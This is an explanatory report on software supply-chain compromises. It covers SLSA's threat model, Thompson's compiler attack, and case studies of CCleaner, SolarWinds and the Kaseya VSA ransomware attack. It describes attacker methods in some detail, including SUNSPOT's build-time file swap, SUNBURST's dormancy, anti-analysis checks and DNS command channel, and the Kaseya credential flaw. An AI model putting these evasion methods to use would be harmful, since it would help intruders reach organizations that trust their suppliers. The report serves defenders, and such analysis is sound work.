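# Software supply-chain compromises as a route into well-defended organizations

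## How trusted software becomes a way in

A software supply chain is all the code, tools, people and services that an organization's software passes through before it runs. In a supply-chain compromise, an intruder reaches victims by first corrupting or abusing software, or a supplier, that they trust. The victims don't have to make a mistake. The intruder's code can arrive with a routine update they install or a routine package that a developer's tools download. Security engineers call the software's supplier "upstream" and its recipient "downstream".

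CISA (2021), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, described a software supply-chain attack as one in which an intruder gets into a vendor's network and corrupts the product before the vendor ships it. Its example was SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The description fits open-source packages less well than commercial products, since many packages have no company behind them. It also leaves out attacks in which an unauthorized person uses a vendor's product that is working as designed.

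### From source code to the customer's machine

Suppose a vendor sells a program for monitoring servers. The program begins as source code, the text that programmers write, stored in a repository that records every change. At this step, the customer trusts the programmers and whoever reviews their work. On an open-source project, the most important of these people are the maintainers, who can accept changes or publish releases. An attacker who can write to the repository can add malicious code to the official source, but anyone who reads the source might notice it.

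SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that classifies threats by where they enter the supply chain, gives two examples of malicious changes to source code. In one, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A second person's review could have caught it. In the other, an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious changes.

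The vendor's programmers also use code written by others. A dependency is outside code that a program needs, and a transitive dependency is a dependency of a dependency. Most of this code comes from a package registry, a public store from which developers' tools download packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The vendor and its customers are therefore trusting people they have probably never heard of. An attacker who corrupts a dependency can get code into the vendor's program, and into every other program that uses the same package, without breaking into the vendor. Each dependency also has its own source, build and distribution, so according to SLSA the same threats recur at every level. In the case of event-stream, a JavaScript package, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version of it with no matching change in its source code.

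A new malicious release spreads quickly because a build that asks for a package's latest version accepts whatever the publisher posted last. In SLSA's model, a registry translates a package name, which stays the same, into a particular file, which changes whenever someone publishes a new version. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, identified by its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents), so that the build does not pick up new releases automatically. A minimum release age setting blocks any package version published less than a set time ago, in the hope that somebody else finds the problem first.

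The benefit of waiting before installing a new release depends on the exposure window, the time between a malicious release's publication and its discovery or removal. A seven-day wait protects against a malicious package that the registry removes within hours, but not one that stays up for a month. The wait also delays urgent security fixes.

Customers run the output of a build pipeline, the automated system that compiles, tests, signs and publishes software (often called "CI/CD", for continuous integration and continuous delivery). They therefore trust the pipeline's administrators and every tool it uses. The pipeline is a better target for an attacker than the source repository, because reviewers read the source code but few people check that the output matches it. At SolarWinds, an implant on the build platform inserted the malicious code during each build. Pipelines also tend to hold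 the passwords and keys needed to publish releases, which are themselves worth stealing.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and which pipeline produced a piece of software. It would have helped users of The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose published version did not come from its supposed source. It helps less if the attacker controls the pipeline that writes the record. For this reason, SLSA's Build Level 3, currently its highest build level, requires the platform to keep the signing key where the build steps can't access it.

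Next the vendor signs the finished program. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark showing that the program came from the holder of a given key and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker who can use the key can therefore pass off any program as the vendor's. SLSA treats access to the key as the registry itself when customers accept only packages signed with it, because whoever has the key decides what those customers will install.

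The program then goes to a download server or a registry, whose operators the customer also has to trust. An attacker who compromises this step can replace the file without changing the source code or the build. At Codecov, which makes a code-testing tool, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from directly.

The last step is the automatic update. The customer's copy of the software periodically contacts the vendor, fetches the new version and installs it, usually without anyone on the customer's side checking it. The customer is relying on everyone upstream, so an attacker who has corrupted any earlier step can use the update to deliver malicious code. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks*, written with the US standards institute NIST, lists hijacked updates and undermined code signing among three common techniques.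 Turning updates off is a poor defense. According to the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, automatic patching has been critical in guarding against older kinds of attack, and attackers have adapted by putting malicious code into products that are then distributed through legitimate channels.

### What a signature proves, and what source code hides

According to NIST (2018), a properly implemented signature shows who controlled the code at the time of signing and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show what the code does. If an attacker adds malicious code before signing, the signature covers that code too, and shows the customer only that it arrived unmodified from whoever signed it.

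Reading a program's source code is not enough to establish that the program is safe. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture of Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, explains why. Thompson altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a password known to him when it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into each new copy, even if the source no longer contained them.

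Thompson could then delete every trace from the source. The existing compiler, already in machine form, would still produce corrupted compilers from clean source, and those would produce corrupted login programs. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea for the attack to an earlier US Air Force critique of Multics, an older operating system.

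A company that has to buy its software cannot follow Thompson's moral literally. SLSA addresses the same difficulty but assumes that everyone must trust some platforms. It recommends keeping their number small, examining them thoroughly, and checking automatically that each program came from one of them. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than any claim that it is clean. SLSA instead advises tracing every program back to source code that others can inspect, because individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials, and sometimes turn malicious. Corrupt build tools, such as Thompson's compiler, can undermine SLSA's approach, and a hostile maintainer can undermine Thompson's.

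### Four routes

Attackers have entered the chain in four main ways, which differ in what the attacker has to steal or earn.

To alter a vendor's build, attackers must break into the vendor and stay long enough to learn how the product is built. Their code then goes to every customer in a genuine, signed release. The attackers behind SUNBURST, the SolarWinds backdoor, worked this way.

An attacker can abuse a vendor's management tool without corrupting a release. Companies buy remote-management software to run commands and install programs on many machines at once, and anyone who gains control of its server can do the same. Checking the tool's signature or provenance doesn't help, because the tool is authentic.

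A package takeover usually begins with a maintainer's account. With a stolen password or access token, the attacker publishes a new version under a name that thousands of builds already accept. A provenance attestation can expose the release if it did not come from the project's usual pipeline, provided that somebody checks. (A cruder relative of this route is to upload a package whose name resembles a popular one. CPO Magazine reported imitations of Django, a Python web framework, under names such as "diango". That method depends on a developer's typing error, where a takeover exploits trust that the developer has already given.)

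An attacker can become a maintainer without stealing anything, by patiently contributing useful work until the project hands over authority, as happened with the compression software xz utils. The attacker is then a legitimate source, so malicious releases pass checks on origin. SLSA explicitly does not cover producers who ship malicious software on purpose, though it may force an open-source producer to put malicious code in the public source, where someone could find it.

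### Why well-defended organizations run outside code

A hardened target is an organization whose own perimeter, staff and monitoring make direct intrusion difficult. Such an organization still buys its operating systems, backup programs and security scanners, and many of these need high privileges to work. A backup program, for example, must be able to read every file. According to the CISA and NIST guidance, as reported in Security Affairs' *CISA, NIST published an advisory on supply chain attacks*, organizations are exposed because many outside products require privileged access and many need frequent contact with the vendor's network. Most customers also accept a product's default settings without asking whether it needs the permissions it requests, according to CPO Magazine's account of the same guidance.

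The organization has defences, but it has made an opening in them for its suppliers. Cisco Talos (2017), the threat-research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, observed that many organizations rarely scrutinize files from common software vendors as closely as files from untrusted sources. CISA and NIST cautioned that these attacks typically take strong technical skill and long commitment. That seems right for an attack on a vendor's build, but less clearly so for the theft of a publishing password. How much effort the indirect path takes compared with a direct break-in varies from case to case.

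### CCleaner, 2017

Intruders can reach a large technology company even through a utility like CCleaner, which clears temporary files from personal computers. Its maker, Piriform, claimed more than 2 billion downloads by November 2016. On 11 March 2017 intruders used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-desktop account on a Piriform developer's computer, according to TechSpot's *Avast reveals how attackers compromised CCleaner last year* (2018). From 12 April they recorded keystrokes on four of the company's machines, including what programmers typed into their development tools. Sometime before 4 July they placed their malware on the build server. The security company Avast bought Piriform, already compromised, on 18 July. This chronology comes largely from Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018).

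Version 5.33 came out on 15 August. Cisco Talos found that it carried a valid Piriform signature and came from the official download server. Once installed, the hidden code waited ten minutes, probably to outlast automated analysis. If the user had administrator rights, it then sent the attackers a profile of the computer; if not, it shut itself down. Talos noticed the installer on 13 September while testing a new detection product with customers, and the security firm Morphisec reported it separately. Users had been exposed for about four weeks. When Talos published its analysis, only one of 64 antivirus engines recognized the file.

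Customers downloaded the corrupted CCleaner installer 2.27 million times. According to Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017), 1,646,536 computers contacted the attackers' server, and 40 of them received a second stage of malware. All 40 belonged to high-tech and telecommunications companies.

Cisco Talos at first found 20 such machines in a database that covered only four days. Avast's chief executive told eWEEK, in *CCleaner Attack Targeted Telecoms, Network Hardware Providers*, that it was safe to assume there were hundreds. Investigators then found the attackers' backup of the database, which went back to 18 August but had a 40-hour gap in September. The figure of 40 could therefore be slightly low, but the estimate of hundreds now looks wrong.

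The attackers' server made the selection by comparing details of each computer, including its company domain, with a list that the attackers could edit. Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* reported that the list at one point included Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Sony, VMware and Cisco. Not all of these intended targets received the second stage. The two companies with the most affected machines (Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NEC of Japan, to judge by their domain names) were missing from the list by the time the server went down. Avast took this to mean that the attackers removed each company once they had delivered the second stage to it. The logs also showed that the attackers were interested in internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, any of which could have given them access to further victims.

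It is much less clear how far the attackers got inside those companies. Avast found a remote-control tool called ShadowPad on Piriform's computers and believed it was the intended third stage, but found no sign of it on any customer's machine. Avast had also cautioned that malware on one office computer does not mean the company's network has been compromised. According to eWEEK, CCleaner was not on Cisco's list of approved programs, so employees there would have had trouble installing it.

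## SolarWinds: a backdoor inserted while the software was being built

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software for monitoring and managing computer networks. Many Fortune 500 firms and much of the US government used it, according to Krebs on Security (2021), a news site that covers computer crime. In 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, in Orion updates that it had signed as its own. Investigators call the backdoor SUNBURST and the program that inserted it SUNSPOT.

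### From first access to disclosure

SolarWinds first dated the intrusion to 4 September 2019, but in May 2021 its *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had been inside its development environment and internal systems for at least nine months before October 2019. At a conference that month, its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said the intruders had begun probing the network as early as January 2019 (Dark Reading, *SolarWinds CEO*, 2021).

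Nobody has established how the attackers got into the network. SolarWinds listed three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee, for instance with a phishing email. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

The intruders used those nine months for research. They stole credentials, read employees' email and moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products. Another file may have come from the company's customer portal, whose databases recorded the internet addresses that had downloaded its software and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers. SolarWinds could not determine what the files contained. If they included the portal data, the intruders had a rough idea of who used Orion before they distributed the backdoor.

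By August 2019 the attackers were setting up servers to control the operation, according to Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In October they tested whether they could alter Orion, and an update containing their test code went out to customers without anyone noticing. They built the known copy of SUNSPOT on 20 February 2020, if its internal timestamp is accurate, and SolarWinds signed one of the corrupted files on 24 March. The backdoor went out in Orion releases between March and June. SolarWinds found no trace of it in more than 70 other products.

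FireEye, a large US security company that had itself been a victim, publicly disclosed the backdoor on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). By then the intruders had been in SolarWinds' systems for nearly two years and customers had been exposed for more than eight months, so even waiting a month to install the update would not have helped.

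### How SUNSPOT altered the build

CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, published *SUNSPOT*, its analysis of the implant of that name, in January 2021. According to the analysis, the implant ran on a build server under a name that resembled an ordinary Windows component, and it started whenever the server did. Once a second it checked the running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that SolarWinds used to compile Orion. It checked this often because it had to change the source code before the compiler read it.

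When SUNSPOT found MSBuild running, it inspected MSBuild's memory to see which project was being compiled. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT prepared to replace a source file with a version containing the backdoor. It could replace several files, but the copy CrowdStrike examined replaced only one.

SUNSPOT replaced the original file only if two checks passed. First, it compared the original file's hash with a stored value, probably to make sure that the replacement matched the version of Orion being built. If SolarWinds' programmers had edited the file in the meantime, the altered build might have failed, and somebody would have investigated. SUNSPOT stored the replacement in encrypted form, so it also checked the replacement's hash to make sure that it had been decrypted correctly.

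SUNSPOT then backed up the original file and replaced it with the altered one, which the compiler processed along with the rest of Orion. When the compiler finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

The inserted code contained instructions to suppress compiler warnings about itself, so that nothing unfamiliar would appear in the build logs. SUNSPOT kept its own encrypted log under a name that suggested a file from VMware, a common business program. It also had a way to shut down quietly, because killing it halfway through a swap might have left a half-altered source file and caused the kind of build error the operators were trying to avoid. CrowdStrike concluded that the intruders understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the implant, which fits with the months they had spent in the company's systems.

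### Why source review and signing both missed it

The intruders never changed SolarWinds' source repository, so a reviewer could have read every line of Orion in it, and every recorded change, without seeing the backdoor. The malicious version of the file existed in readable form only on the build server during a build, and the original was back in place afterward. As with Thompson's compiler, clean source code produced a corrupted program, but SolarWinds' compiler was unmodified and correctly compiled the altered file that SUNSPOT had substituted.

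SolarWinds signed Orion after the build, so its signature also covered the backdoor. FireEye found that the corrupted component was signed with a genuine SolarWinds certificate. A provenance attestation would not necessarily have exposed the backdoor either, since it would have named the correct repository and pipeline.

In principle, SolarWinds could have detected the tampering by compiling the same source on a machine that the intruders did not control and comparing the results. The company later adopted a version of this idea, which is related to reproducible builds. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three. According to Krebs on Security, Ramakrishna warned that other companies might well have build processes like the one SUNSPOT had exploited. The warning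 was reasonable, because the attack relied on the ordinary practice of building a product once and trusting the result, rather than on any carelessness peculiar to Orion's programmers.

### What SUNBURST did on a customer's server

After a customer installed the update, SUNBURST did nothing for about two weeks. FireEye found that it compared the current date with the date on its own file and stayed dormant until a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days had passed. A company that tested the update for a week would have seen Orion working normally.

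The backdoor then ran only if it was inside Orion's own process and on a machine that belonged to a Windows domain, the system through which an organization manages its computers and accounts. It looked for security products and malware-analysis tools. SUNBURST stored its list of these tools as hashes, which made the list hard to read. If an analysis tool was running, the backdoor stopped and tried again later. It disabled some security services by changing their Windows settings, then also waited before trying again.

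If everything looked safe, SUNBURST contacted its operators through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to translate names into numerical addresses. Servers make such lookups all the time, so one more is unlikely to attract attention. SUNBURST looked up a long name under a domain that the intruders controlled. The name contained an identifier for the machine and an encoded form of the victim's internal domain name, so the lookup gave the intruders a good idea of whose network they had reached before they sent the backdoor any instructions.

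If the reply contained an address in certain ranges, SUNBURST shut down for good. If the operators were interested, the reply directed it to a second server, through which they could make it profile the computer, transfer files or run programs. SUNBURST disguised this traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds feature, and hid the results of its reconnaissance in one of Orion's configuration files. Incoming commands looked like ordinary technical data.

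After this point, the operators carried out most of the intrusion by hand. In at least one case, they used SUNBURST to install a program called TEARDROP, which FireEye believed they used to load a customized version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulated attacks. They preferred to log in with stolen credentials, and often removed the backdoor once they had ordinary remote access. They gave their own servers names copied from the victim's network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. CrowdStrike's chief executive told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the operators also exploited weaknesses in how Windows verifies identity. They could create false credentials and impersonate real users to move between machines, and from a victim's own network into its cloud services.

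Acting CISA director Wales (2021) told the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* that the intruders used privileges gained on an organization's own network to reach email and other data in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud. For many confirmed victims, the intruders seemed to be mainly after sensitive but unclassified communications.

### From 18,000 recipients to about a hundred victims

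Wales called the organizations that received the malicious update "exposed" and those that the intruders then entered "compromised". Press reports often failed to distinguish between the two. The figure of 18,000 comes from SolarWinds' download records and is an upper limit on the number of exposed customers.

In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser responsible for cybersecurity, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies as compromised, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). The intruders therefore pursued about 0.6 percent of the 18,000 recipients.

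The true share was probably lower, because Neuberger was counting victims of the whole campaign, some of whom the intruders had reached by other means. SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, and it worked from a sample of DNS data. But DNS data was a reasonable source, because the backdoor had to make a DNS lookup to reach its operators, and the company's estimate is close to the government's. Earlier in 2021, SecurityWeek's *CISA Says Many Victims of SolarWinds Hackers Had No Direct Link* put the number of organizations that had received further malware at a few hundred, which now looks too high.

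The intruders had good reason to be selective. According to FireEye, they set up dedicated servers and addresses for many of the individual intrusions, which takes time and people. Each additional victim also raised the risk of detection. With limited staff and 18,000 possible entry points, they could pursue only the organizations that interested them most.

SolarWinds identified two groups of recipients who were never at risk: customers who downloaded the update but did not install it, and customers who installed it only on a server without internet access. In the second group, the backdoor was present but could not reach its operators. Keeping a monitoring server off the internet was probably the least expensive precaution in the case, and it worked without anybody knowing that there was an attack.

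### What the intruders took

Intruders stole the programs FireEye used to imitate real attackers when testing its clients' security. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress the intruders had spent "several months" in the company's network before it noticed them. Few companies had more practice at finding intruders, since investigating break-ins was a large part of FireEye's business.

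Microsoft confirmed in December 2020 that it had found malicious SolarWinds files on its systems. According to SecurityWeek, the company also said it had found no evidence that anyone had used those systems to attack others. That assurance concerned Microsoft's customers and did not address what the intruders might have taken from Microsoft itself.

Krebs on Security reported that investigators had found TEARDROP on networks at the US Departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and at the Administrative Office of the US Courts. The operators installed TEARDROP on networks that they wanted to explore further. There is no public inventory of what each department lost. Neuberger said that the impact varied from agency to agency and that the intruders had probably compromised any files or emails on a network they had entered. That is a prudent assumption when cleaning up a network,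 but it does not show that the intruders copied everything.

Many of the private victims were technology companies. The White House said they included companies whose products could be used to launch further intrusions. SecurityWeek reported that Wales saw no sign of a second supply-chain compromise in the campaign, so the intruders do not seem to have used the products this way by early 2021.

### How FireEye noticed

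In late November 2020, FireEye's staff looked into an alert that somebody had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive the codes needed to log in to the company's network. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, as FireEye's chief executive acknowledged in written testimony to Congress, so this one would have been easy to dismiss. FireEye eventually had more than 100 people working almost around the clock to find out what had happened.

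Just before Thanksgiving, Mandia took the case to the NSA in person, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). In early December, FireEye announced the theft of its tools. By mid-December, its investigators had traced the intrusion to Orion.

A login detail on one employee's account exposed the intruders, months after the update had let them in. Neither FireEye's regular defenses nor anyone else's had caught the corrupted component. The Washington Times (2021) quoted Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who complained that the "multibillion-dollar U.S. government cybersecurity enterprise" had missed the operation too. Neuberger attributed this partly to the intruders working from inside the United States, where US intelligence agencies have little view of private networks. Using addresses in the victim's own country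 therefore made the intruders' logins look ordinary and also kept their traffic out of the agencies' sight.

FireEye thought the intruders' operational security was among the best it had seen, but it listed several signs that other organizations could look for. One machine might log in to many others under many different accounts, which is rare in normal work. An employee's account might log in from two places too far apart for the employee to have travelled between them in the time. Because the intruders gave their own computers names copied from their victims' networks, an organization could search public internet scans for its computer names at unfamiliar addresses. These signs appear only after an intruder is inside, so spotting them can shorten an intrusion but can't stop the update from being installed.

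On the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to shut down affected Orion systems. Wales testified that within 72 hours every such agency that reported using an affected version had taken it offline.

### Victims whom the intruders reached without Orion

The intruders in the "SolarWinds hack" reached some victims by routes other than Orion. In early 2021 Wales told the Wall Street Journal that about 30 percent of the victims CISA had identified had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and that the intruders had entered some of them before the backdoor shipped. CISA had already described the corrupted update in an alert as only "one of the initial access vectors".

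Microsoft warned Malwarebytes and others that the same group had targeted them through Microsoft's cloud services. Malwarebytes, a security company, said it used no SolarWinds products. According to SecurityWeek, the investigation firm Volexity found that the group had broken into one US think tank several times and had used Orion in only one of those attacks. The group had also compromised some victims' Office 365 accounts before the backdoor existed, and Wales told the Senate that investigators did not know how it had first got in. He wanted people to think of the whole affair as a sustained intrusion campaign in which SolarWinds was one part.

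The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret because CISA did not tell SecurityWeek whether "no direct connection" covered organizations that had received the malicious update but did not use Orion in their daily work. Two security companies, Qualys and Fidelis, said they had received it because they were analyzing the software. If the figure is about right and applies equally to Neuberger's later count, the intruders reached about 76 of her 109 victims through Orion. That is consistent with SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100 and amounts to 0.4 percent of the update's recipients.

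This weakens the case somewhat as evidence about hardened targets, because it counts against the idea that the intruders needed Orion. They were skilled and patient, and they had other ways in, at least one of which worked repeatedly against the same think tank. Perhaps they could have reached the Treasury or FireEye by another route. But at the organizations they did enter through Orion, the victims' own administrators installed an ordinary update that put a working backdoor on an internal server. Whatever the alternatives might have required, the intruders evidently thought this route was worth more than a year of preparation.

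### Who was responsible

The attribution became firmer over about four months. FireEye at first gave the group the neutral label UNC2452, and CrowdStrike declined in January 2021 to link the malware to any known adversary. On 5 January, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the intruder as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as intelligence gathering (CISA, *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, 2021).

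On 15 April the US government formally blamed the compromise on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, whose hackers are also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) stated that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this assessment but did not give the evidence for it. The UK also blamed the SVR that day, as Ashdown (2021) reported for the defense publisher Janes. Australia and the European Union issued statements of support, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

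CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that FireEye pointed to the intruders' careful collection of data, the specific keywords they searched for and the type of breach. These are signs of espionage by a disciplined service, but taken alone they would fit more than one country. Mandia said he had suspected Russian foreign intelligence very early on, but he called this a gut feeling, drawn from more than two decades of investigating such attacks. FireEye's analysts merged UNC2452 with APT29 in May 2022. Several governments and an experienced private investigator therefore blamed the SVR, and there is no strong reason to doubt them. However, outsiders can't check the most important step because the evidence for it remains secret.

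The US response included sanctions on six Russian technology companies that the government said supported Russian intelligence's cyber programs, and the expulsion of ten officials from Russia's mission in Washington. Both measures also responded to other Russian actions. On the White House press call, a reporter asked why the operation deserved a response, given that the United States and its allies also spy through computer networks. An official replied that the compromise had given the SVR the ability to spy on, or potentially disrupt, more than 16,000 computer systems. The government was objecting to the SVR's access as well as how it used that access. On that view, the operation also harmed the thousands of recipients whom the intruders ignored.

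## Kaseya VSA: ransomware sent through a remote-management tool

On 2 July 2021, criminals encrypted files at hundreds of businesses around the world through VSA (Virtual System Administrator), a remote-management program made by the Miami company Kaseya. They took over servers on which Kaseya's customers ran VSA and used its normal software-installation function to put ransomware on other people's computers. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, they did not have to alter the vendor's product.

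### One server, many clients

VSA can do almost anything a system administrator does, including installing software, applying patches, adding users and making backups, according to the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that finds and reports security flaws. A central server issues instructions, and a client program on each managed computer carries them out. The client program needs high privileges to install patches.

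VSA's users are mostly managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computers. A dentist's office, for example, rarely has its own IT staff, and outsourcing is cheaper than hiring someone. The provider keeps its costs down by looking after many clients from one server, so it needs standing control of all their machines. The CyberWire's *The Kaseya ransomware attack* quotes Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks, who said that these tools need wide openings in the firewall and that people tend to assume their traffic is legitimate.

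A flaw in VSA could therefore give an attacker access to many providers' servers and, through each server, control of many clients' computers. Kaseya had more than 35,000 customers, who between them managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses (Kaseya, 2021).

Criminals had already attacked Kaseya customers through VSA in February 2019, when the ransomware group GandCrab exploited an old flaw in a VSA add-on and hit 126 of them, according to Tenable's *CVE-2021-30116* (2021). Much of that group later re-formed as REvil, the group behind the 2021 attack.

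### The warning in April

According to *Report DIVD-2021-00002* (Janssen, 2021), DIVD researcher Wietse Boonstra found six previously unknown flaws in VSA on 23 March 2021 and a seventh on 2 April. DIVD found more than 2,000 VSA servers reachable from the internet and told Kaseya about the flaws on 6 April.

By late May Kaseya had fixed four of the seven flaws for all its customers, though DIVD's records differ on the exact dates. According to Oudshoorn in *DIVD-2021-00011*, on 26 June, 81 days after the warning, Kaseya fixed the flaw that REvil later exploited, but only in the cloud version it hosted itself. Customers who ran VSA on their own servers still lacked the fix when REvil attacked six days later. They received it on 11 July.

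All the known victims were in the unpatched group. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* repeats Kaseya's statement that there was no evidence that any cloud customers had been compromised. The fix may have protected them, though Kaseya did not think the attackers had tried to attack them.

*Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021) discusses whether DIVD should have warned customers as well as Kaseya. Breedijk compared the problem to a car that unlocks and starts when somebody kicks the bumper in the right place. If the finder tells every owner, thieves will soon learn the trick, and even a vague warning about the bumper might be enough of a hint. He also praised Kaseya for responding promptly.

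However, customers could evidently disconnect quickly when they had a reason to. Once the attack had begun, DIVD and Kaseya urged them to switch off their servers, and the number reachable from the internet fell from more than 2,000 to 140 within 48 hours. But few customers would probably have given up their main working tool for three months because of a warning without details. DIVD's silence seems defensible, but it could protect customers only while no attacker knew of the flaw. It is still unknown how the attackers learned of it.

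### A flaw in how clients identified themselves

DIVD released the full technical details in April 2022. The details showed what Sterk (2022), in *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case*, called "a serious design flaw" in how VSA's client program proved its identity to the server. The server issued credentials to client programs so that it could recognize them. According to DIVD's *CVE-2021-30116*, an outsider could also obtain such credentials, and the server accepted them for services that client programs were never meant to use.

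Correcting either of these two mistakes would have made the attack much harder. The server could have issued credentials only to machines an administrator had approved, or limited those credentials to the few actions a client program needs.

The attackers used at least one more flaw to run commands once they were past the login. Breedijk wrote that they used two flaws, one of which DIVD had reported, while the security firms Huntress and TrueSec identified three. DIVD's work limited the damage somewhat, since one of the flaws Kaseya fixed in the spring would have let REvil carry out the attack more efficiently.

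### The afternoon of 2 July

REvil's core group wrote the ransomware and ran the website where victims negotiated, while affiliates broke into networks in return for a large share of each ransom. The affiliate behind the Kaseya attack chose the Friday before the US Independence Day holiday, when many security staff were likely to be away.

Cisco Talos (2021) saw the first malicious command at about 10:31 a.m. US Eastern time. The program carrying the ransomware first ran at 12:26 p.m., and Talos's products began to detect the attack at 12:32. Kaseya learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. and shut off its cloud service within the hour. Just after 4 p.m., it publicly told customers to switch off their own servers. The warning came too late for many of them, and one of the attackers' first steps on a compromised server was to lock out its administrators.

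The instruction to install the ransomware came from the provider's usual server through the usual client program, so it looked like any other job from the provider. The ransom demands varied between victims, so Talos thought the attackers had studied each server's settings to see whom they had reached. REvil's affiliates usually stole data and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, but Talos saw no sign of either in this attack. The attackers seem to have given up some of their usual leverage to hit many victims at once.

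### Fifty providers or a million machines

Kaseya said on 5 July that the attackers had breached about 50 of its customers and, through them, 800 to 1,500 other businesses. A day later it put the number of breached customers at "fewer than 60", according to Security Magazine's *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack* (2021). Each breached customer therefore led to 13 to 30 other victims on average.

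REvil's claim to have infected more than a million systems was almost certainly a large exaggeration. It does not directly contradict Kaseya's figure, which counted businesses rather than individual computers. But a million computers spread over 1,500 businesses would average nearly 670 each, and Kaseya described many of these businesses as having fewer than 30 employees. REvil also had a motive to exaggerate, since it was trying to sell a decryption tool and could justify a higher price if the damage seemed greater.

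Kaseya, by contrast, had an incentive to understate the number of victims. Outside experts suspected that its estimate was too low, according to The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). DIVD, which had no product to protect, later gave a figure of more than 1,500 organizations. The true number is probably near or somewhat above the top of Kaseya's range.

The number of businesses affected also doesn't show how much some of them lost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported victims in at least 17 countries. In Sweden, most of the Coop chain's 800 supermarkets closed over the weekend because their cash registers stopped working. The attack reportedly also took more than 100 kindergartens in New Zealand offline.

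### The ransom, the key and the arrests

The attackers at first asked some victims for about $40,000, and soon afterward for around $500,000. On 4 July REvil offered a universal decryptor, a program that would unlock every victim's files, for $70 million in Bitcoin. As The CyberWire remarked, it was never clear who was supposed to pay, since neither Kaseya nor any government seemed likely to.

On 22 July Kaseya announced that it had received a universal decryptor from a "trusted third party". It later emerged that the FBI had already obtained a key by getting into REvil's servers. According to the House Oversight Committee's (2021) letter to the FBI's director, the bureau withheld this key for nearly three weeks, which fits the date of Kaseya's announcement.

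The FBI withheld the decryption key because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group. REvil's platform went offline before the operation began, so the victims' wait for the key achieved nothing. Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, summarizing a Washington Post report, cited analysts' estimates that releasing the key earlier could have saved victims millions of dollars. A government assessment, though, found the harm less severe than officials first feared.

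US prosecutors charged Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, with the attack. Polish authorities had arrested him on 8 October 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts, and on 1 May 2024 a court in Texas sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. The sentence covered more than 2,500 ransomware attacks, not just the one on Kaseya, according to the Justice Department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

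The group's leaders have been harder to reach. In January 2022 Russia said it had arrested 14 alleged REvil members. In April 2026 German police identified a Russian, Daniil Shchukin, as the head of GandCrab and REvil, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Russia does not extradite its citizens, as Jacobs noted in *German police identify REvil and GandCrab mastermind now living in Russia*.

### Whether this was a supply-chain attack

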